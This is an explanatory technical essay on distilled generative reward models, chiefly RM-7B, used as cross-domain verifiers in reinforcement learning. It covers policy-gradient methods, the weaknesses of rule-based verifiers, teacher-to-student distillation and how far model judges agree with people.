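# Distilled generative reward models as cross-domain verifiers for reinforcement learning

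## Why does reinforcement learning need a verifier, and where do fixed rules fail?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the *policy*, on its own attempts. The policy answers a question several times, a *verifier* scores each answer for correctness, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few lines of code can verify answers in arithmetic, but they usually can't in law or clinical medicine, where the right answer is a phrase that can be worded in many ways.

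A distilled generative reward model is meant to fill that gap. It is a small language model that takes in a question, a stored correct answer and the policy's answer, and outputs YES or NO. It is called "distilled" because it is trained on the verdicts of a much larger model. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one with 7 billion parameters, RM-7B, and used it to train policies on college exam questions in at least 48 subjects.

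### The training loop

A training step starts from a question $x$ with a stored correct answer $a$, drawn from a dataset $D$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, samples one or more answers $y$. The verifier gives each a reward $r(x,a,y)$, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training tries to make the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,a,y)\big]$$

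The awkward part is that $\theta$ does not appear inside the reward. Changing the parameters changes how often each answer comes up, and nothing else. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, deals with this through the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. For a single question, the derivation that Su and colleagues give takes two steps:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y[r]=\sum_y r\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

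The last expression is an average over the policy's own answers, so we can estimate it by sampling a few of them. For each sampled answer, the algorithm finds the change in parameters that would make the answer more probable, then adjusts the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. This version treats the whole answer as a single action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this suits language models better than treating every token as an action, because the reward arrives only once the answer is complete.

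The formula uses only the verifier's output, the number $r$. Nobody has to differentiate the verifier or inspect its internals, so it can be either a string comparison or a 72-billion-parameter language model.

Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so in practice one subtracts a baseline, and what remains is the *advantage*: how much better an answer did than some standard of comparison. Two common algorithms take the standard from other answers to the same question. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For $k$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

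$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j \qquad\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

Suppose the policy gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Under RLOO, the right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1/3. Under GRPO, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58, which is the same pattern on a larger scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the two methods differ in practice mainly in how they keep the policy from changing too fast. It also notes that RLOO's gradient estimate is exactly unbiased because each answer's baseline leaves out that answer's own reward. With either method, if all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verifier about that question.

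### Reference answers, verdict labels and preferences

The older source of $r$ is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model trained on many such comparisons then scores new answers. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed positive reward to a verifiably correct answer and 0 to any other. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name still in use.

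Changing the reward also changes what people have to supply, and "no human annotation" can mean the absence of several different things. ExamQA, the set of 638,000 exam questions that Su and colleagues use, includes a civil engineering problem that asks for a retaining wall's safety factors against sliding and tilting. An expert wrote its *reference answer*, "2.67; 1.73", once for the exam, and the same answer can be used to check every reply. If the policy replies that the wall has a factor of 2.67 for sliding and 1.73 for tilting, the judgment that this reply matches the reference is a *verdict label*. Each reply needs its own verdict label. A *human preference* is a person's opinion that one reply is better than another, which they can hold even if both replies are wrong.

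Su and colleagues use no human preferences, and no human verdict labels to train RM-7B or compute rewards. The verdicts come from a large language model. The method still needs reference answers, and domain experts wrote all of them in ExamQA. The abstract's phrase "without costly human annotation" therefore applies only to the verdicts.

Reinforcement learning needs an automatic verifier because it produces too many answers for people to mark during training. The main experiments use 30,000 questions, mostly with four answers each, so a single pass requires 120,000 verdicts. Nobody can mark these answers in advance, because the policy produces them during training. A reference answer only has to be written once, and exam boards and textbook publishers have often done this already, but every training step needs new verdicts.

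### What fixed rules miss

The automatic verifier that needs the least compute is a rule-based one. It extracts the final answer from the policy's text and compares it with the reference answer, either by exact match or with some allowance for differences in number format and algebraic form. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). Most of its errors are false negatives, because a correct answer can be written in many ways and the reference gives only one.

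*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) collects examples from mathematics. An angle of $0.5\pi$ is the same as 90°, and "3 hours" is the same as "180 minutes", but a program that compares symbols does not recognize this. One question asks how many intersection points the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon have. The reference answer is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners out of $n$. A model answered $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$, which is the same quantity multiplied out, and the rule-based verifier rejected it. It also rejected 45° where the reference answer was $\frac{\pi}{4}$.

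A unit converter and an algebra package could handle these cases. It is harder to see what would help with the ExamQA philosophy question that quotes Laozi on knowing the world without leaving the door. The reference answer is "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". If a policy replied that Laozi thinks knowledge doesn't depend mainly on experience, a teacher would probably accept the answer, even though it shares almost no words with the reference. ExamQA began as multiple-choice questions, and Su and colleagues removed the wrong options to turn it into a free-form set. The reference is therefore the text of an option that the policy never saw, and the policy could match its wording only by luck. Some of the weakness of exact match on ExamQA comes from this conversion.

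A false negative can train the policy away from a right answer. If the second of the four answers above were also right but written in unexpected notation, correct verdicts would give rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, and RLOO would give the second answer an advantage of +2/3. With the false negative, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and its advantage is −1/3, the same as for the two wrong answers, so the update makes it less likely. If it were the only right answer, all four rewards would be 0 and the question would drop out of training.

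In the preprint of the main study, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that 60.3% of their mathematics questions have a single-term numerical answer, the kind that rules can check, compared with 45.4% of their multi-subject questions. They don't explain how they counted, and the 2026 version omits the figures, so I would treat them as a rough indication. The figures also don't measure how accurately rules grade answers, since a rule can mark some short phrases correctly and can fail on a number with a unit attached.

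Fixed rules have looked good partly because researchers picked datasets on which they work, such as those with short reference answers. Reference answers average 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems on which much RLVR work relies. In the school mathematics questions that Su and colleagues collected from Chinese educational websites, the averages range from 33.7 words at elementary level to 53.9 at high school level, and the answers often include reasoning or cover several sub-questions.

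Huang and colleagues measured the errors of three commonly used rule-based verifiers. They had several language models answer questions from four mathematics datasets, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 8,000 answers as matching the reference or not. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, some of them from a fifth, general-science dataset. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers against these labels. The verifier from VERL, a training library, mostly compares strings, while those from the Qwen team and Hugging Face also parse mathematical notation.

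On mathematics, precision was about 99% or higher for all three: when a rule accepted an answer, the answer was almost always right. Recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, was another matter. These are the figures for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models that supplied answers:

| Recall of each verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
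|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline average recall of 86% is for the VERL verifier alone, as is the low of 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. The other two verifiers average 92% to 93% on mathematics, so parsing the notation recovers about half of the correct answers that string comparison rejects. Better rules therefore help where answers have a formal grammar to parse. In general science, which here includes physics and finance, even the best of the three verifiers rejects 42% of correct answers, and the Hugging Face verifier rejects more than half.

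Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. For the Hugging Face verifier, it averaged 92% on answers from the two DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning, and was clearly higher on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and can be written in more ways. That seems plausible, but the weaker models also reason more briefly, so the comparison doesn't separate strength from style. If the explanation is right, it is a particular problem for training, because the same verifier will produce more false negatives as the policy improves.

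Other audits also found that verifiers reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite one study in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. This is a share of the rejections, so it isn't comparable with the recall figures above. In another study, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two researchers who both report "rule-based rewards" may therefore have trained their models on quite different signals.

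Making the rule more lenient is not enough either. In their preprint, Su and colleagues tried giving partial credit for words an answer shares with the reference. The policy trained on this reward with REINFORCE scored 20.3% on the multi-subject test, compared with 24.2% for the all-or-nothing rule. They suspect that correct answers lost credit for containing extra words. Leniency can also let wrong answers through. The same survey describes a verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

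For program code, the verifier instead runs the program against a set of tests. The wording of a solution doesn't affect the result, and the typical error is to pass a program with a fault that the tests don't cover.

### Language models as verifiers before RM-7B

Rules can't recognise a paraphrase, so the obvious remedy is a verifier that can. Researchers had already tried this in two ways. One is to prompt a strong general model to act as the judge. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, was trained with GPT-4o in this role. This approach needs no training data for the verifier, but it requires a call to a large model for each of those 120,000 answers.

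The other way is to train a dedicated verifier. Su and colleagues cite *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), whose reward model compares mathematics answers with references and took about 800,000 examples to train. At the same rate per subject, a verifier for ExamQA, which covers at least 48 subjects, would need more than 38 million.

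## How is a small cross-domain verifier distilled from a large judge?

Su and colleagues trained RM-7B on 160,000 examples across all its subjects, a fifth of the number used to train the Kimi verifier for mathematics alone. The examples came from an ordinary reinforcement learning run in which a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acted as the verifier. This model is called the *teacher* because its verdicts, first used to reward a policy, were then used as labels to train RM-7B, a model a tenth of its size.

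### Where the questions come from

The original ExamQA is in Chinese, so Su and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translate the questions and answers into English. They set aside 6,000 randomly chosen questions for testing and kept the rest for training. The reference answers are about four words long.

The collection has no subject labels, so GPT-4o-mini also sorted the test questions into 48 subjects. It left 15.8% unclassified. Of the rest, 9.9% are basic medicine, 9.2% are law, and only about 0.2% are linguistics. If the training questions have the same mix, fewer than a hundred of the 40,000 used to train RM-7B concern linguistics, so it was trained on very few examples from the smaller subjects.

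To check the translation, the team had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 questions and answers back into Chinese, then compared the results with the originals using a model that represents each text as a vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.956, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. That rules out large-scale mistranslation, but it's weaker evidence about details, because such scores can stay high when a number changes or a "not" is dropped. The score also doesn't show whether a question still makes sense without its multiple-choice options, which the team removed. For example, one psychology question describes an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments and asks what it belongs to. The reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". A student who could see the options might well pick that answer, but several other categories seem just as reasonable without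 them.

### From 40,000 questions to RM-7B

To follow the pipeline through an example, suppose the 40,000 questions include an agronomy question from ExamQA. It asks which physiological processes can occur under light in the mesophyll cells and bundle sheath cells of wheat. The reference answer is "Production of ATP and [H]". ATP is the cell's energy carrier, and [H] is textbook shorthand for hydrogen bound to a carrier molecule such as NADH.

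The policy in this first run is Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning. It answers every question four times, reasoning first and putting its conclusion on the last line. The four last lines might be "production of ATP and [H]", "respiration, which yields ATP and NADH", "photosynthesis" and "carbon dioxide fixation". The first two are right because both kinds of cell respire. The other two are wrong because photosynthesis in wheat happens only in the mesophyll cells.

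The teacher then receives the question, one of these last lines and the reference answer. Its instructions are to output YES if the two answers "match exactly" and NO if they don't, or if the answer is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, with no explanation. "Match exactly" is an odd instruction for a verifier that is meant to accept correct answers in different wording. Applied literally, it would exclude the NADH answer. To accept that answer, the teacher has to compare meanings and interpret [H], which requires some knowledge of biology even when the reference answer is provided.

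Suppose the judge's verdicts on four answers to one question are YES, YES, NO and NO. RLOO uses these verdicts as rewards to update the policy. The pipeline also stores each verdict with its question, reference and answer, producing four training examples. One pass over 40,000 questions produces 160,000 examples.

In the next stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned sibling of the policy, learns to predict these verdicts. Write $c_i$ for the teacher's verdict on example $i$, $y_i^{T}$ for the last line of the answer, and $\pi_\phi$ for the verifier with parameters $\phi$. Fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss

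$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\phi\big(c_i\mid x_i,a_i,y_i^{T}\big),\qquad N=160{,}000.$$

If the student gives YES a probability of 0.6 on the NADH answer, that example adds $-\log 0.6\approx 0.51$ to the sum. At 0.95 it adds only 0.05. If the teacher had output NO, the same 0.95 on YES would add about 3.0, so the correction is strongest when the student assigns high probability to the label the teacher rejected. Su and colleagues trained the student, RM-7B, in a single pass of 1,250 updates with batches of 128, or about 160,000 examples. Their table of settings lists a maximum of 1,600,000 samples, which is either a loose upper limit or a typo with an extra zero.

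RM-7B then replaces the teacher as judge while a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trains on 30,000 questions. None of these come from the first 40,000, so RM-7B can't rely on having seen a reference answer before. If the compliments question is among the 30,000, RM-7B would have to decide whether, say, "building self-esteem" matches "Self-awareness guidance". The reward is either RM-7B's verdict or its probability of YES. The answers it judges still resemble those it was trained on, since they come from the same base model and the same sort of exam.

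The distillation step seems to matter. When REINFORCE used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without fine-tuning as the verifier, the policy scored 10.9% on the multi-subject test, down from 15.0% before training. With the distilled RM-7B as the verifier, it scored 31.2%. Under GRPO the gap was much smaller, 27.1% against 30.3%. Su and colleagues suspect that the undistilled model assigns too low a probability to YES for correct answers, even when its plain verdict would be right. If so, the 160,000 examples partly train the verifier to assign higher probability to its verdicts.

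The two versions of the study give different sources for the first 40,000 questions. In the preprint, Su and colleagues took 20,000 from their Chinese school mathematics data and 20,000 from ExamQA. The 2026 version lists only ExamQA. Yet many scores of policies trained with RM-7B are identical to the decimal in both versions, such as that 31.2%, or 62.9% on school mathematics with RLOO and soft rewards. Two separately trained verifiers would be unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so the published RM-7B is probably the preprint's, with mathematics in its training data. In that case, only about 80,000 of its training examples come from ExamQA, and its results on school mathematics don't show that a verifier trained on college exams can judge answers to another kind of question.

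### Which design choices did anyone test?

The verifier receives only the last line of an answer. This keeps its input short and prevents a long, persuasive argument earlier in the answer from affecting its verdict. But if a policy spreads a two-part answer over two lines, the verifier receives only the second part, and a correct conclusion earns full reward even if the reasoning behind it is bad. Su and colleagues did not compare this with giving the verifier the whole answer.

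Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, extract the final answer by looking for a box or a phrase such as "the solution is:", and give a reward of −0.5 when they find neither. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, instead have the verifier find the answer in the entire response. They argue that extraction rules often fail on long chains of reasoning, which contain intermediate results and revisions. Their approach avoids the fragile extraction step but gives the verifier far more text to process.

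RM-7B's training examples come from a policy that was still learning while it produced them. They therefore include the base model's early answers, which tend to be wrong and messily formatted, as well as its better later ones. Su and colleagues write that this "may enhance the robustness of the trained reward models", but they did not test this by training a second verifier on answers from a fixed model.

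A more certain benefit is that the verifier was trained on answers much like those it would later judge, because the policy that supplied the examples and the one that RM-7B rewards both start from Qwen2.5-7B. RM-7B may be less reliable for other policies as a result. When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B instead, yes-or-no rewards from RM-7B brought it to 23.1% on school mathematics, against 49.7% with the teacher's rewards. But on the multi-subject test the same policy did slightly better with RM-7B, 8.5% against 5.7%, which unfamiliar answers alone don't explain.

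### Should the verifier reason before it judges?

RM-7B outputs one token per answer, while a verifier that reasons first may write hundreds, so its reasoning needs to improve the verdicts a good deal to justify the extra computation.

Much of the case for reasoning comes from verifiers that have no reference answer. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes models fine-tuned to answer whether a solution is correct, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. A variant that wrote out its reasoning first, and took a majority vote over several attempts, did better still. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier of this kind chose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But these verifiers have to reason through the problem to find mistakes, while a verifier with a reference only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

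Chen and colleagues tested reasoning in that easier setting by having GPT-4o judge the same answers with and without it. On a test set of 6,122 answers, reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% and the cost from $13.09 to $20.15. On a second set, drawn from unfamiliar datasets, reasoning lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 95.9%. Accuracy in mathematics changed by less than a tenth of a point on either set, even though showing that two formulas are equal can take several lines of algebra. GPT-4o was already right about 95% of the time, so it had little room to improve, and the result may not hold for harder comparisons.

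Su and colleagues tried to make their verifier write out its reasoning. They had no written reasoning for it to imitate, so they trained it by reinforcement learning. It did worse than plain distillation, though they don't report by how much. This is thin evidence against reasoning, because they changed the training method and the output format together. Ma and colleagues instead fine-tuned their verifier to write a chain of reasoning before its label, but they didn't compare it with a version that leaves the reasoning out. They acknowledge no trade-off in accuracy, only that a full-size Gemini model would be too expensive to use as the verifier. A single-token label seems a sensible default for four-word reference answers, but it's unclear whether it suits long or technical ones.

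### Other recipes

RM-7B is one of several small verifiers from 2025 that learned from larger models. These verifiers differ most in how much their training relies on the larger model's judgments. Ma and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, relied on those judgments entirely. Ma's team took questions from educational websites and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight answers to each. They discarded questions on which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on Gemini's answers and verdicts.

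Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label every answer twice, with a different prompt each time. People then checked the answers on which the two labels differed, along with the answers to harder mathematics questions. The team also rewrote answers to add variety, for instance by replacing option letters with Roman numerals, or an expression with three to five equivalent ones.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, were the most selective. They collected over 1.3 million responses, had three Qwen2.5 models judge each one, and discarded those on which all three agreed as too easy. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then judged the rest under several prompts, and 54,420 responses on which its verdicts agreed became the core of the training set. Human annotators reviewed the cases still in dispute, most of which went into a test set, VerifierBench. The team used the annotators' notes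 on why judges go wrong to guide the creation of another 24,294 synthetic examples, and added 18,118 more to teach the verifier to recognize rewritten formulas.

| Verifier | Base model | Source of verdicts | Training data | Subjects | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-7B, from Su and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 160,000 answers from one improving policy | 48 or more college subjects, probably also school mathematics | YES or NO |
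| General-Verifier, from Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini's answers to web-collected questions | Mathematics, sciences, finance, humanities | Reasoning, then true or false |
| xVerify, from Chen and colleagues | 14 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from five families | GPT-4o, with human checks | 43,204 answers from 15 models, including rewritten ones | Mathematics, multiple choice, short answers, classification | Correct or incorrect |
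| CompassVerifier, from Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Agreement among model verdicts, with human checks | 96,832 examples, 44% of them synthetic | Mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning | Correct, incorrect or invalid |

The "invalid" label in the last row covers answers that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse the question, as well as defective questions. RM-7B must label all of these NO.

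Only Liu and colleagues measured how much their choice of data contributed. Their 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 84.0% on VerifierBench when trained on the 54,420 core examples alone. Adding the formula examples raised this to 86.7%, adding the examples built from judges' errors raised it to 86.4%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%. RM-7B, which is the same size and was trained on almost three times as many examples as the core set, scored 78.5%. This suggests that hard or disputed cases are more useful for training than easy ones. RM-7B's data must contain many easy cases, since its starting policy gets only about 15% of ExamQA right. However, the comparison favours CompassVerifier because its training and test data came from the same collection process.

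Size seems to matter less than data for straightforward comparisons. On Chen and colleagues' own test set, the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was right 96.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model 97.5%. CompassVerifier gained more from size on VerifierBench, rising from 85.0% at 3 billion parameters to 90.8% at 32 billion.

Several of RM-7B's developers work at Tencent, but a 2026 system from the company's Yuanbao team uses separate reward models for mathematics, logic and science instead of one verifier for everything (*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*). Each model is trained to predict whether an answer is equivalent in meaning to the reference, with the two-outcome form of the loss that RM-7B uses. The team keeps exact matching where the answer is deterministic. It doesn't report results for a single shared verifier, so its choice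 of separate models isn't evidence that a shared one would have failed.

### What passes from teacher to student

The loss function determines much of what a student can learn from its teacher's mistakes. Take a group of answers that the student can't tell apart, and let $p$ be the share of them that the teacher accepts. If the student gives YES a probability $q$ on all of them, and NO the rest, its average loss is

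$$\ell(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),\qquad \ell'(q)=-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The derivative is zero at $q=p$, so the best the student can do is to reproduce the teacher's acceptance rate.

Suppose all the answers in the group are correct paraphrases, and the teacher accepts 80% of them and rejects the others for no consistent reason. The student learns $q=0.8$. If its verdict is the more likely token, it accepts every answer, and the error rate falls from 20% to zero. Now suppose the teacher accepts only 30%, because it tends to take "match exactly" literally. The student learns $q=0.3$ and rejects every answer, so the error rate rises from 70% to 100%. Choosing the more likely token therefore removes errors the teacher makes less than half the time, but the student always repeats those the teacher makes more than half the time. Su and colleagues define their yes-or-no reward as a token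 sampled from the verifier's probabilities, which would reproduce the teacher's error rates of 20% and 70%. Their soft reward would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

The teacher's verdict on any one answer doesn't seem to vary much. When Su and colleagues replaced its single verdict with a majority vote over up to ten, its agreement with GPT-4o barely changed. Distillation can still smooth out another inconsistency, in which the teacher reliably accepts one paraphrase and rejects a very similar one. Voting can't correct this because the teacher repeats the same mistake each time, but a student that treats the two paraphrases alike will average the teacher's verdicts on them.

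This may be part of why the student can outperform its teacher. On VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues measured 66.6% accuracy for the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and 78.5% for the student, RM-7B. The comparison disadvantages the teacher, though, because the test set consists of items on which smaller Qwen2.5 models disagreed, and because the teacher was given a general prompt while RM-7B had the one it was trained on. The teacher's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. On another benchmark, it was 78.5% under one prompt and about 63% under another. In their preprint, Su and colleagues offer a different explanation for the student's success as a source of rewards: its responses became more stable during training.

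Human annotators marked as wrong most of the answers that Liu and colleagues' model judges could not agree on, which suggests that such judges lean towards accepting answers. A student trained only on a judge's verdicts would learn the same bias, and more verdicts from that judge wouldn't correct it. Using a single model family may make this worse. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify on five families partly because other researchers had found that model judges favour models related to them. In the main RM-7B experiments, the policy, the student and the teacher are all Qwen2.5 models, so the training data would contain no sign of any blind spot they share.

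A student can also fail to match its teacher's verdicts. Of 50,000 sampled answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, the verifier that Ma and colleagues trained on Gemini's verdicts accepted 78.7%, while a rule-based verifier accepted 22.2%.

Distillation can also make the student lose general abilities. When Liu and colleagues gave RM-7B and xVerify an unfamiliar judging prompt, both completely failed to follow the instructions. CompassVerifier, whose training included many rewordings of the prompt, stayed above 86% accuracy. Failing on new prompts does no harm during reinforcement learning, because the prompt never changes, but anyone who reuses RM-7B has to keep its original prompt.

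## How closely do language-model judges agree with each other and with people?

RM-7B learned to judge from the teacher's verdicts alone, so its value depends on how often those verdicts are right. Su and colleagues argue that they usually are, citing the teacher's close agreement with GPT-4o and human annotators. That agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

### Measuring agreement

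On 500 randomly chosen ExamQA answers, the teacher's verdict matched the human one 92.9% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 71% are, a program that outputs NO every time, without reading anything, also agrees with people 71% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave YES at its current rate but to answers picked at random. The program that always outputs NO has a kappa of 0.

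The teacher's kappa against people was 0.827. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.929-0.827}{1-0.827}\approx 0.59$$

Chance alone would therefore produce 59% agreement. The teacher's agreement is about 34 percentage points higher, which is 0.827 of the 41 points possible above chance.

We can also estimate from the 59% how many answers were right. If two judges each accept a share $q$ of the answers, they agree by chance on $q^2+(1-q)^2$ of them, which is 0.59 when $q$ is about 0.29. The other solution, 0.71, is implausible on an exam this difficult. Su and colleagues don't say which model wrote the answers, but a trained policy seems more likely because the untrained one gets only about 15% of ExamQA right.

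Kappa doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. If the teacher and the annotators each accepted about 144 of the 500 answers, the teacher's 36 or so errors would split evenly into 18 wrong answers accepted and 18 right answers rejected. The teacher would then have accepted 5% of the wrong answers and rejected 12% of the right ones, and one in eight of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The true split is unknown, and it matters for training because the two kinds of error affect a policy differently.

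### Agreement on exam answers

Su and colleagues first compared the teacher with GPT-4o. Kappa was above 0.87 on the 6,000 multi-subject test questions and above 0.85 on 9,000 school mathematics questions. By a common convention, anything from 0.81 up counts as "almost perfect". They then compared both models with people on the 500 answers, and broke the results down by field:

| Field | Answers | Kappa, teacher and people | Kappa, GPT-4o and people |
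|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 98 | 0.726 | 0.767 |
| Humanities | 21 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| STEM | 163 | 0.868 | 0.860 |
| Social sciences | 129 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| Unclassified | 89 | 0.753 | 0.861 |
| All | 500 | 0.827 | 0.834 |

The humanities result is based on 21 answers, so changing one verdict would move kappa by about 0.1. The teacher's raw agreement there was 99.0%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 21, so the teacher's figures are probably averages over several runs.

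Both models did worst in applied sciences, which matters because this field includes medicine, the largest subject in ExamQA. But with 98 answers, the teacher's kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so the true value could be as low as 0.57 or about as high as the one for STEM. The breakdown can't show that judging is harder in medicine than in engineering, or that the teacher is equally reliable in every field.

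Majority voting barely changed the teacher's agreement with GPT-4o (the standard deviation of kappa was below 0.004), and it didn't bring the teacher closer to people either. On a separate sample of 100 answers marked by people, a single verdict from the teacher gave a kappa of 0.857, and no number of votes up to ten did better. The lowest kappa, 0.810, came with two votes, where a tie counted as YES. Changing one verdict in this sample moves kappa by about 0.024, so the teacher disagreed with people on only six to eight answers, depending on the number of votes. GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.882, disagreed with them on about five.

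GPT-4o agreed more closely with people on mathematics. Huang and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.93 over five datasets of 200 answers each. Kappa ranged from 0.96 on DeepscaleR to 0.91 on both Skywork-OR1, a difficult mathematics set, and the general-science questions. ExamQA may be harder to judge because, without the original answer options, it's often unclear how specific an answer has to be. The two studies also used different prompts and different proportions of right and wrong answers, and those proportions affect kappa.

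### Ordinary and difficult cases

None of these figures is for RM-7B. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide an outside test in *VerifyBench* (not to be confused with VerifierBench). They collected reasoning questions from 41 sources and answers from 22 models. At least two people marked each answer against its reference, and a third settled any disagreement. The ordinary set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

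To build the hard set, the team had five models judge answers from a pool of about 1.45 million, then sampled from those on which the models split three to two. After people marked the sample, 1,000 answers remained, and 709 of them were wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Always NO | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based verifier | 67.0% | 76.0% |
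| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the teacher | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| RM-7B | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion parameters | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model | 95.9% | 87.9% |

The ordinary results are consistent with those on ExamQA. Half the answers in this set are correct, so chance agreement is exactly 50%, and the accuracies correspond to kappas of 0.85 for the teacher, 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for RM-7B. This is good evidence that distillation preserved the teacher's ability on typical answers, including those from many models new to RM-7B.

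The teacher's 62.4% accuracy on the hard set is largely a result of how the set was selected. The teacher was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set. On every answer in it, either two or three of the five were right, so their average accuracy should be no higher than about 60%, however good they are on other answers.

GPT-4o and RM-7B were not used in the selection, yet they barely beat a program that always outputs NO. RM-7B may not beat it, because its scores for the four types of answer imply an average of 66.6%, not the published 72.2%. The rule-based verifier did better than both, mainly because it rejects most answers and most of the answers here are wrong. The results for CompassVerifier and gpt-oss-120b show that a judge can judge many of these cases correctly.

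Language models are used as judges because they can handle paraphrase, but this is one of their weaker points. GPT-4o was right 93.3% of the time on the ordinary set when the reference was a specific string, such as a name, but 85.3% of the time when the comparison depended on meaning. Yan and colleagues also found that judges often reject correct values listed in a different order, or an unsimplified equation.

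### Why a reference answer makes judging easier

With a reference, a judge can compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. Yan and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving the same models the same answers with and without the reference:

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the teacher | 92.4% | 77.3% |
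| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Without the reference, the teacher's error rate rose from 7.7% to 22.7%. A model with 4 billion parameters was far more accurate with the reference than one with 235 billion parameters was without it, which helps explain why a verifier as small as RM-7B can work. The smallest Llama model gained nothing from the reference, so a judge needs some minimum competence to use it.

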